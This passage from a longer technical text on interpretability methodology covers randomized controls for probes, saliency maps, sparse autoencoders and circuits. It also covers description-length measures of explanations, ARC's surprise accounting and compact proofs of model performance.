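| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This change has this effect under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the change will work on new jailbreaks |
| On one jailbroken prompt, a certain change would have caused a refusal | The change would have worked in that run | The change will work on other prompts |

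By this standard, a high score for a neuron's description supports only a claim about when the neuron activates. If removing a circuit changes the model's behaviour, that supports a claim about the effect of this kind of removal on the tested prompts, but it doesn't show that the behaviour could arise only in that circuit. Joshi and colleagues consider claims about particular cases the hardest to verify. Such claims are easier to test in networks than in most systems scientists study, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. This shows how the change affects the model's output on that prompt. To extend the result to other prompts, the researcher needs to explain what they have in common with the tested one.

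Even the right type of evidence may not single out one explanation. Joshi and colleagues call a quantity identifiable if the evidence determines it, apart from differences that don't matter for the question. Interchange interventions can easily fail to identify the algorithm a model uses. If a researcher always replaces a whole layer at the last position that can affect the answer, the output will always be the source's answer. Every algorithm that solves the task would produce this result, so the test can't distinguish between them. The swap in the equality task was more informative because it replaced one comparison and kept the other.

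The choice of inputs also limits what an intervention can show. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts that differ in some respect. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method can't separate them and may find a single direction that mixes the two. An intervention on that direction could still work on every held-out pair from the same collection. More pairs of that kind wouldn't show which concept the direction represents. A researcher would need texts in which the sentiment changes while the topic stays the same.

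## Would the same method also explain a random network?

More varied texts can show which concept a direction represents, but not whether the method would have found a convincing direction in any network. To check that, researchers use a randomized control, running the same analysis on a network with random weights or on shuffled labels, where there is no learned mechanism to find. If the method returns an equally good explanation there, its explanation of the trained network is weak evidence of a mechanism. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps fail this check because they aligned an algorithm almost perfectly with untrained Pythia models.

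Suppose a network that takes two digits has random weights, and its 100 answers follow no pattern. An explainer who lists 60 of the answers in a lookup table will match all 60, whether the network is this one or the one that adds, so the perfect match is no evidence that either network follows a rule. Suppose another explainer is limited to rules of the form "the last digit of ra + sb + t", where a and b are the input digits and r, s and t are constants. One of these rules fits the adding network perfectly, and almost certainly none fits the random one, so a perfect match from this explainer is good evidence that the network follows a rule.

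### Random labels for probes

Because researchers train probes on labelled examples, a probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured a probe's capacity to do this. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model.

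The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. "Run" is a verb in "they run" and a noun in "a long run", but in the control task it might be tagged as an adjective both times. These tags don't depend on grammar, so a probe has to recognize each word and remember its tag. Testing on held-out sentences doesn't prevent this memorization, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences.

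Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a held-out text has 1,000 words, of which 950 also occur in the training text. A probe with enough capacity to memorize every word will get about 950 random tags right. If it also gets 960 real tags right, its selectivity is about 1 percentage point. A probe that gets 960 real tags right but only 500 random ones has a selectivity of 46 points. Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorized a great deal, but it doesn't prove that the probe memorized the real tags.

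The table gives Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units removed much of its capacity to memorize, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the usual way to restrain a probe, but it didn't help here. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the large probe did slightly better with random answers (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). Researchers can also measure a probe's capacity by counting the bits needed to describe what it has learned.

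Hewitt and Liang also tested an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe predicted the real tags with 96.3% accuracy from this network and 96.6% from ELMo's second layer. Judging by accuracy alone, training would seem to have added almost no information about parts of speech to that layer. But the probe's selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the second layer. Individual words are harder to recognize from the second layer, so a probe that is equally accurate there probably relies more on grammatical information.

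This comparison also shows a problem with selectivity. The same linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right from ELMo's first layer and 65.2% from the second, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after finding that its own probe, which works by prompting a language model, scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points less than on real ones. By this measure, it would be the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

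### Saliency maps that barely change

Researchers who explain image classifiers ran similar controls a year earlier. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that a method identifies as relevant to the network's answer. The simplest kind, the gradient, shows how much a small change in each pixel would change the score for the chosen class. Guided backpropagation modifies the gradient by setting negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network's ReLU units.

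In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomized the weights of trained classifiers one layer at a time, starting from the output, and compared the saliency maps before and after. The maps from the gradient and from GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer, changed substantially. Those from guided backpropagation barely changed, even after every layer had been randomized. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without using a network.

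Some methods multiply the gradient by the input. After the network was randomized, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, but which pixels counted for or against the answer was no longer related to which did in the original map. The outline comes from the image. In a picture of a handwritten digit, for example, black background pixels have the value 0, so the product there is 0 regardless of the gradient, and the map takes the shape of the digit. Someone who judged the maps by eye could easily accept one from a random network.

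Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks got more than 95% of the training labels right but did no better than guessing on new images, so they had memorized the training set. The maps from guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, so a reader couldn't have used them to tell a network that memorized its data from one that learned to recognize digits.

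A method can also fail this test because of the images. If a picture contains only one object, even very different networks may depend on the same pixels. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and passed the test because its maps for a random network were visibly different. Its original failure shows only that its maps were uninformative about those networks on those images.

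### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Features from sparse autoencoders have the same problem when researchers judge them by how well their descriptions predict activations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of each model whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder and then took the fuzzing test, judging from each description whether marked words activate the feature.

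In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest, the random versions scored noticeably lower. Heap's group also ran the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each word, so that even two occurrences of "stop" had nothing in common. The scores then fell almost to chance, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure, though it couldn't reliably distinguish trained models from random ones.

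The features themselves were different. To measure how specific a feature is to particular tokens, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t),

where p(t) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its most strongly activating texts. A feature that activates only on "stop" has an entropy of 0. One that activates equally on "stop", "halt", "cease" and "quit" has an entropy of 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later features respond to more abstract things. In the random models it stayed low, because many features responded to only one or a few tokens. Such features are easy to describe and easy to score well on, especially when the test contains no near misses.

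One reply is that the features autoencoders find in random networks are real. A random network still starts with a fixed vector for "stop", and its layers preserve much of that information. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few active features, x = Dz, where z lists their strengths and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same few active features in new directions. An autoencoder that finds a "stop" feature in Wx has found a feature that was already in the input. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random nonlinear layers may even make this sparse structure more pronounced.

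Under this reply, the features can be legitimate, but a high score doesn't show that the model learned a mechanism. If a "stop" feature can come from the text alone, finding one in a trained model is no evidence that training produced it. Researchers would need to show what the trained model adds, such as features that respond to a meaning expressed in many different words. Heap's group leaves open whether autoencoders find something more in trained models, and claims only that the average scores don't show it.

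Retraining the autoencoder is another way to find a difference between trained and random networks. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports high detection scores for autoencoders trained on a random GPT-2, but the features didn't recur across training runs from different starting points.

### Randomizing the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. In one baseline, the decoder vectors, which are the features' directions, stay at their random starting values. In another, the encoder vectors stay random, which largely fixes the texts that activate each feature. A "soft-frozen" baseline lets each decoder vector move but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or higher.

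The baselines came close to ordinary autoencoders on common tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions predicted activations, and 0.69 against 0.72 when a single feature had to identify a concept such as sentiment. On a test of editing facts, such as changing Paris's country to Japan without changing the language spoken in Paris, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

The most striking of these results comes from the soft-frozen version, which isn't very random. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude. A vector that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction. When the decoder vectors couldn't move at all, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the features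 had descriptions that scored above 0.7. The tests can therefore detect severe randomization, but they are poor at distinguishing a well-learned set of directions from a partly learned one.

Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well with mostly the wrong features.

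Part of a description's score may also come from clues in the test texts. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a small scoring model trained without descriptions reached 83% of the score that the same model reached when trained with them, so the texts evidently contained clues about which of them activated the feature. A blank description is therefore a useful control alongside a random network.

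### A dead salmon in a scanner

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about one test in twenty will come out positive by chance when there is no real effect.

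*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" to mean any analysis that returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. To demonstrate one, the researchers ran 300 texts from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights. They averaged the activations over each text, found the main directions of variation in each layer and correlated them with whether the review was positive. Several correlations had p < 0.05. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted the sentiment of held-out texts better than chance.

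The correlations are easier to deal with. If the researchers had tested 10 directions in each of 12 layers, for example, they would have expected about six false positives among the 120 tests, and a standard correction should remove them. It wouldn't remove the probe's success, because a random BERT still has a distinctive vector for "terrible", so its activations do contain information about sentiment. But that doesn't mean BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

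The paper's remedy is to compare the trained network with B randomized copies instead of with guessing. The researcher applies the same method to every copy and computes

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

If training made no difference, the trained network would be one more random draw. With 20 copies, each of the 21 networks would be equally likely to come first, so the trained network would beat all the copies with probability 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below 0.05. If one copy matched it, p would be 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 copies, p could be as low as 1/101.

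An appendix applies this test, with 100 copies, to three probing tasks.

| Task and model | Compared with simple guessing | Compared with randomized copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | All layers much better | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech, BERT | Better | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Location of named places, Pythia 160M | Much better, even before the first layer | Significantly better by the final layers |

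The researchers warn against concluding that the other BERT layers contain no information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the word vectors and survives random layers, so what matters is how much the trained layers add. The sentiment result also doesn't show that the trained layers add nothing, since their advantage over the random copies grew towards the later layers.

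In the task about places, a linear probe on Pythia's word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude, but only about 38% after those vectors had passed through random layers. Random layers therefore lose some of the information, and a trained layer that beats 38% might only have preserved what was already in the word vectors. To show that the trained layers add information about geography, researchers also need to beat the 45%.

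### Choosing what to randomize

Randomizing a whole network many times can take a lot of compute, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests controls that take less. A researcher can apply a random rotation to one layer's activations, which mixes the neurons but keeps all distances and angles the same. This can test a claim about individual neurons, but not an ordinary linear probe, which could learn the rotated direction and score the same. A researcher can also give random weights to only one block of layers, to find out whether a result depends on what that block has learned. Each control takes at most one extra run of the model on each input.

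Shuffling labels also takes little compute, but it can make a control too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that learn to solve physical equations, whose solutions vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling the values of a physical quantity across space destroys this smoothness, so any smooth quantity will beat the control, including one that a random network would compute. *PhysSAE* instead compares each network with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations, and counts only results above the 95th percentile of the results from those networks.

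Shuffled labels can instead be the stricter control. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examines a direction in Llama 3.2 3B that seemed to carry information about a cue. Removing it had a much larger effect than removing directions chosen only to match the general shape of the activations. But removing a direction fitted by the same procedure to shuffled cue labels reproduced most of the effect.

A control should preserve any pattern that a method could exploit without finding the mechanism. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. The researchers shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position, which preserved this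 pattern. All 50 main probes still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

Controls are especially important when a language model writes the explanation, because it may describe a typical network instead of the one it was given. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gave a language model the weights of image classifiers and asked what they did. When the researchers shuffled the weights, the model became less confident but still identified the network as one for natural images. A more revealing test kept the weights intact and changed only the order of the outputs. The model labeled the outputs in their usual order for CIFAR-10, a standard set of images, and misidentified all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. That was a single run, but a reader who had traced the weights to the outputs would have noticed the change. *Same Fix,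 Different Weights* (2026) includes untrained networks in its tests of Claude and always offers "untrained / random weights" as a possible answer.

### Random circuits

For circuits, researchers can keep the trained network and randomize which parts belong to the circuit. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) built each random circuit by adding random paths from the network's input to its output until the circuit had a chosen number of connections. They then tested whether a published circuit matched the full model's performance more closely than at least 90% of the random ones.

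Wang's circuit for indirect objects and the circuit for later years in GPT-2 small both beat random circuits, even those containing 90% of the model's connections. Two circuits from smaller transformers, one that completes repeated sequences and one that names function parameters, beat random circuits with 30% of the connections. It would be very hard to get such results by picking connections at random.

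Shi's group also set three stricter tests, which don't ask for comparison with random circuits of the same kind:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the model should be about equally likely to outperform each other on an input. If the circuit does better on 80 of 100 prompts, it fails, even if the average scores are close.
- **Independence.** Once the researchers disable the circuit, how well the rest of the model does on an input should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
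- **Minimality.** Every connection in the circuit should matter. The researchers add random paths to the circuit, measure how much it matters when they remove a connection from one of them, and use these presumably useless connections as the standard of comparison.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs written directly into a transformer's weights | Pass | Pass | Pass |
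| Repeated sequences | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Function parameters | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two programs show that a correct circuit can pass all three tests. None of the circuits found in trained models was equivalent to its model. Removing about half the connections in the later-year circuit, or about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, had little effect on how closely the circuit matched its model. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no violation, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss violations.

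### Better than random and still wrong

The two largest circuits did best against random circuits and worst on the stricter tests. Beating a random baseline shows that an explanation captures something specific to the trained network, but this may be only part of the mechanism or a by-product of it.

For example, the false explanation "it counts up from the first digit" predicts all 100 answers of the network that adds two digits, but would match only about 10 answers of a random network. The correct explanation would get the same scores, so comparison with a random network can't solve the identifiability problem of choosing between the two.

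A feature can also pass a shuffling test when its label is wrong about what the feature does. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the largest difference in a feature's average activation between two groups of texts was 31.55. When the researchers shuffled the group labels 200 times, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55 (p < 0.005). This is excellent evidence that the feature distinguishes the two groups. But the paper warns that a feature's label may not describe its effect on the model's output if the label is based on the texts that activate the feature most, and shuffling the group labels can't reveal that mistake.

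## Is the explanation shorter than the behaviour it explains?

A lookup table can reproduce the outputs of a random network just as accurately as those of a network that adds, but it has to store every answer. The table therefore grows with the number of inputs, while a rule stays the same length however many inputs it covers. Researchers can look for memorization by comparing the length of an explanation with the length of the behaviour it explains.

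The idea comes from statistics. Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978. It broadly holds that the shortest description of a set of data provides the best explanation of it (*Minimum Description Length Revisited*, 2019).

### Counting bits

The description length of some data D under an explanation E has two parts:

L(E) + L(D | E)

L(E) is the number of bits needed to write down the explanation, and L(D | E) is the number needed to write down whatever the explanation does not determine. An answer with probability p under the explanation takes log₂(1/p) bits. An answer that follows with certainty therefore takes 0 bits, and one of ten equally likely digits takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

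Consider again the network that adds two digits, and an explainer who knows its answers to 60 pairs.

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits for the 60 answers, given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 199 | 199 |
| A table of the 60 answers | 199 | 0 | 199 |
| "The answer is even if both digits are even or both are odd, and odd otherwise" | 3 | 139 | 142 |
| "The last digit of a + b" | 10 | 0 | 10 |

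The addition rule takes 10 bits because it is one of 1,000 rules of the form "the last digit of ra + sb + t", and log₂ 1,000 is about 10. The rule about even and odd numbers is one of eight similar rules, so it takes 3 bits, but it leaves five possible digits for each answer. Adding a couple of bits to identify the kind of explanation wouldn't change the ranking.

The table of answers is as long as the answers it lists, so it compresses nothing. It grows to 332 bits if the explainer learns all 100 answers, and to 3.3 million bits if the network accepts any two numbers below 1,000 and still outputs one digit. The addition rule takes 10 bits in every case.

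Description length can also handle exceptions. Suppose the network adds but gives a wrong answer to 3 of the 60 pairs. About 30 bits are enough to state how many exceptions there are, which pairs they affect and what the network answers. The rule plus its exceptions takes about 40 bits, still far fewer than the table.

For a network with random answers, the table is the right explanation, and a much shorter one almost certainly doesn't exist. There are 10^60 possible tables of 60 answers but fewer than 2^180 descriptions shorter than 180 bits, so fewer than one table in 600,000 can have a description that short. The same is true of arbitrary facts, such as who mentors whom.

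These figures depend on the language of the description. If the network outputs the larger of its two digits, none of the 1,000 rules fits, and an explainer limited to them needs the 199-bit table. In a language with a word for "the larger of", the explanation takes a few bits. A language could even have a one-word name for a particular random table. Translating between two general-purpose programming languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translation program, so the choice of language matters less as the data grow. But with only 60 answers, the translation program could easily be longer than the table. The comparison therefore means little unless the explainer chooses a language before seeing the answers.

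### Measuring a probe in bits

Hewitt and Liang used random labels to measure how much a probe could memorize. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead counted the bits needed to learn and transmit the labels.

They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have a network's activations on a text. Only the sender has the labels, such as each word's part of speech, and has to transmit them in as few bits as possible. One method, the online code, works as follows:

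1. The sender transmits the labels for the first 0.1% of the words without compression, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels.
2. The sender and the receiver train identical probes on those labels.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block of labels. A label to which the probe gave the probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger blocks until the receiver has all the labels.

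The sender never transmits the probe, but learning it still adds to the total, because labels take more bits while the probe predicts badly. In the digit example, suppose the first three pairs are 0 and 0, 1 and 0, and 0 and 1. Their answers take 3 × 3.32, or about 10 bits, and single out one rule, so the other 57 answers take none. The total is the same as the 10 bits needed to write down the rule. A learner that only builds a table can't predict any new pair, so its total is 199 bits.

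Voita and Titov tested a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's random tags for comparison. Without compression, the tags would take roughly 5 million bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Bits for real tags | Bits for random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173,000 | 302,000 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96,000 | 515,000 |
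| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115,000 | 717,000 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, which depend only on the word, than on the real tags, which also depend on context. The random tags still took 75% more bits to encode. Comparing accuracy on this layer gave the wrong result for eight of ten probe designs, while comparing description length gave the right result for all ten.

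Voita and Titov also used a two-part code, which directly counts the bits for the probe and removes units the probe doesn't need. On ELMo's first layer, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, compared with 272 and 260 for random tags. The two codes gave similar totals, so the same regularity in the activations seems to let a probe learn from few examples and stay small.

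The method separates trained from random networks less sharply. On a larger set of part-of-speech labels, the online code took 462,000 bits with ELMo's word vectors, 192,000 with its trained first layer and 294,000 with a random first layer. Random layers mix in information about neighbouring words, and that alone produced more than half of the saving. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the two-part code was slightly shorter for the random second layer than for the trained one (54,300 bits against 56,800), though the online code was shorter for the trained one. Studies that use these probes, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still does, therefore also need a randomized control.

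### Choosing an autoencoder by its description length

Training a sparse autoencoder usually penalizes active features but not the size of the dictionary. Suppose we want to describe a million activation vectors, each with 1,000 numbers at 8 bits per number. If the dictionary has one feature for every vector, each vector needs only one active feature, and 20 bits are enough to identify it. This is the best possible result by the usual measure of sparsity, but writing down the dictionary takes 8 billion bits, as many as the original data.

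Suppose a dictionary of 1,000 features can reproduce the same vectors with ten active features each. Each vector then takes about 158 bits, 78 to identify the active features and 80 to record their strengths. The dictionary itself takes 8 million bits. Together, the dictionary and all the encoded vectors take about 166 million bits, or one fiftieth of the memorizing dictionary's total.

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposed choosing autoencoders by description length because the usual objective favours extremely wide, sparse ones. On images of handwritten digits, the best features by this measure were strokes, rather than tiny fragments or whole digits memorized from the dataset. Digits are a convenient test because anyone can recognize a memorized one. In a language model's activations, it would be much harder to tell whether the features that gave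 the shortest description were the right units.

### Splitting a network's weights into short parts

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, applied the same principle to weights. They point out that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long. Their method looks for simple components that add up to the network's weights, with few of them needed on any one input. A component is simple if its matrices have low rank, which means that they read from and write to few directions in the activations. The aim is a short description of the machinery that the network uses on each input.

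The researchers tested the method on small networks with known mechanisms. One network compresses 40 inputs into 10 numbers and then restores them, so its natural mechanisms are the 40 columns of its weight matrix. The method recovered each column's direction almost perfectly (average cosine similarity 0.996), but made the columns about 6% too short. Another network uses 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. The method found a component for each function even though the functions share neurons, but some components also contained part of a second function. In some experiments, the researchers had to make the components reproduce the network's hidden activations as well as its outputs, because the components might otherwise have produced the right outputs by a different computation.

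The method was impractical for larger networks because each component took as much memory as the whole network, and it worked only within a narrow range of settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) switched to rank-1 pieces of single weight matrices, which take far less memory. They trained a small function to predict which pieces the network needs for a given input, then shrank the others by random amounts and penalized any change in the output. This recovered the mechanisms in all the earlier test networks and in two on which the original method had failed.

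In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues scaled the approach up to the language model with 67 million parameters, with their safeguard against lookup tables, which requires that irrelevant components can be removed in any combination. They also added a penalty on how often each component is in use. If a component is fully active on n inputs, the penalty is

n log₂(1 + n).

A component that does two unrelated jobs on 512 inputs each has a penalty of about 10,240. Splitting it in two lowers the total to about 9,220, and splitting it into 1,024 components that each handle one input lowers it to 1,024. This penalty by itself would therefore favour a lookup table, which the safeguard has to prevent.

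The model's average prediction error was 2.72 with every component in place, against 2.71 for the original. It rose to 2.94 with only the components that the method identified as relevant to each input, an error the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The short description therefore leaves out a good deal of what the model learned. Bushnaq's group also acknowledges that a short list of weights isn't necessarily a short account of the computation, because it doesn't describe how the components interact at the network's nonlinear steps. They know of no general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

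Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone don't show which one the model uses. They therefore tie each component to a feature in the activations. To test this on one matrix of Gemma 2 2B, they gave a judge model four examples that activate one component and a fifth that activates a different one. The judge picked out the odd one 62% of the time, compared with 20%, which is chance, for components from the 2026 method. However, this test measures whether components are recognizable, and a feature that had memorized a repeated phrase would also be easy to recognize. Cao and colleagues also dropped the safeguard against lookup tables after finding that it had mixed or negative effects.

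### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses bits to measure how far an explanation accounts for a network's behaviour. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* adds the surprise of the explanation (how many of its details could have been otherwise) to how surprising the behaviour still is to someone who knows the explanation.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

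| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output could be TRUE or FALSE, so each takes one bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, which reduces the surprise of each TRUE to log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates makes the circuit's two halves tend to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78%. That saving is barely enough to offset the 15 bits needed to describe the pattern. The pattern of AND and OR gates adds 7 bits and completes the explanation. It shows that the bottom half is the negation of the top half, just as "not A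 or not B" is the negation of "A and B", so one of them is always true and the output is always TRUE.

Surprise accounting takes the circuit as given and measures how much its structure leads us to expect the behaviour. "Always TRUE" would compress the 256 outputs into far fewer than 23 bits, but it can't explain why this circuit always outputs TRUE, because it doesn't mention the gates.

The same accounting applies to lookup tables. If a network has memorized facts, an explanation that uses some regularity in them may have a lower total than a table that lists them. If no such explanation exists, ARC considers the table good enough.

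ARC's later work replaces the count of bits with a test of efficiency. Under the "matching sampling principle" in ARC's *Competing with sampling*, every network should have an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as running it on random inputs, in about the same time. The explanation can be as long as the network's weights and needn't make sense to a person. The algorithm must derive its estimate from the network's structure, not by extrapolating from examples. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, its known structure suggests an average output of 0, and the algorithm finds an output of 1 on each of 100 inputs. Extrapolating from those inputs would give an estimate of 1, but ARC's algorithm should estimate 100/2^20, or about 0.0001, because nothing in the known structure suggests that other inputs also produce 1.

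An explanation could pass this test by stating the average. ARC therefore splits the input into a context and a remainder, and requires the explanation to estimate the average output well for randomly chosen contexts. If there are enough contexts, a short explanation can't list the answer for each one.

So far, ARC has achieved this mainly for untrained networks. In 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described a method that estimates the average output of a wide random network without running it. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Trained networks contain structure that the method doesn't track. ARC suggests that an efficient compression of the weights might describe the missing structure. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random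 MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), predicts that finding it will require access to the network's training history.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of a network to prove that its accuracy over all possible inputs is at least some number b. They judged each proof by its length, estimated from the number of arithmetic operations, and by its tightness, b divided by the true accuracy. Proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. Running the network on every input proves the exact accuracy, but that proof is in effect a lookup table. An explanation that captures the mechanism should allow a proof that is much shorter than the table and still fairly tight.

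"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" covers 151 one-layer transformers trained on Max-of-K, the task of reading K numbers and outputting the largest. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of them.

The explanation has two steps. The network's single attention head gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copies the number with the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A direct path from the last number to the output bypasses the attention head but contributes very little.

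To shorten the brute-force proof, Gross and colleagues showed that it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. In the input 10, 20, 50, 30, for example, the largest number is 50 and the last is 30. If the network is right whenever the other two numbers are both 10, and whenever they are both 20, it must also be right when one is 10 and the other is 20. They call this the cubic proof because its length grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

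Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation. Since the attention given to a number depends mostly on its size, a proof can treat all sufficiently small numbers together and check only the worst case. It can also replace the matrix of attention scores with a rank-1 matrix that records only how large each number is, and then bound the error this causes. It can use a similar approximation for the direct path.

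| Proof | Approximate operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Worst case over small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Simplified attention scores and direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Cheaper limits on the errors in both | 2 million | 28.3% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than running every input, and it loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. This is strong evidence that the explanation matches the network's structure as well as its outputs. The last three proofs use about the same number of operations at this size, so the further simplifications lose a lot of accuracy for little gain.

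Gross's group also counted how many numbers someone would still have to find by observation after accepting each proof's assumptions. The proof that runs every input leaves about a billion, one for each possible output on each input. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the shorter proofs leave between 4,000 and 8,000.

A proof also tends to give a looser bound when the explanation behind it is less faithful. Some proofs approximate a network's attention scores with a rank-1 matrix, and their bounds were tighter for the trained networks that this approximation fitted better. In the clearest case, the quality of the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness.

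Small errors are the main obstacle to shorter proofs. The attention scores are the product of four matrices, and a rank-1 approximation of the whole product is very accurate. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, which takes less computation, the proven bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful.

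A proof has to assume the worst case for anything it doesn't explain. Suppose an output depends on 1,000 small errors of size 0.01, each positive or negative. If the signs are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.3 in size. Without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for a sum as large as 10. If the right answer leads by 1, the network is almost always right, but the proof can't show it. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel, and that the problem will be worse in deeper networks.

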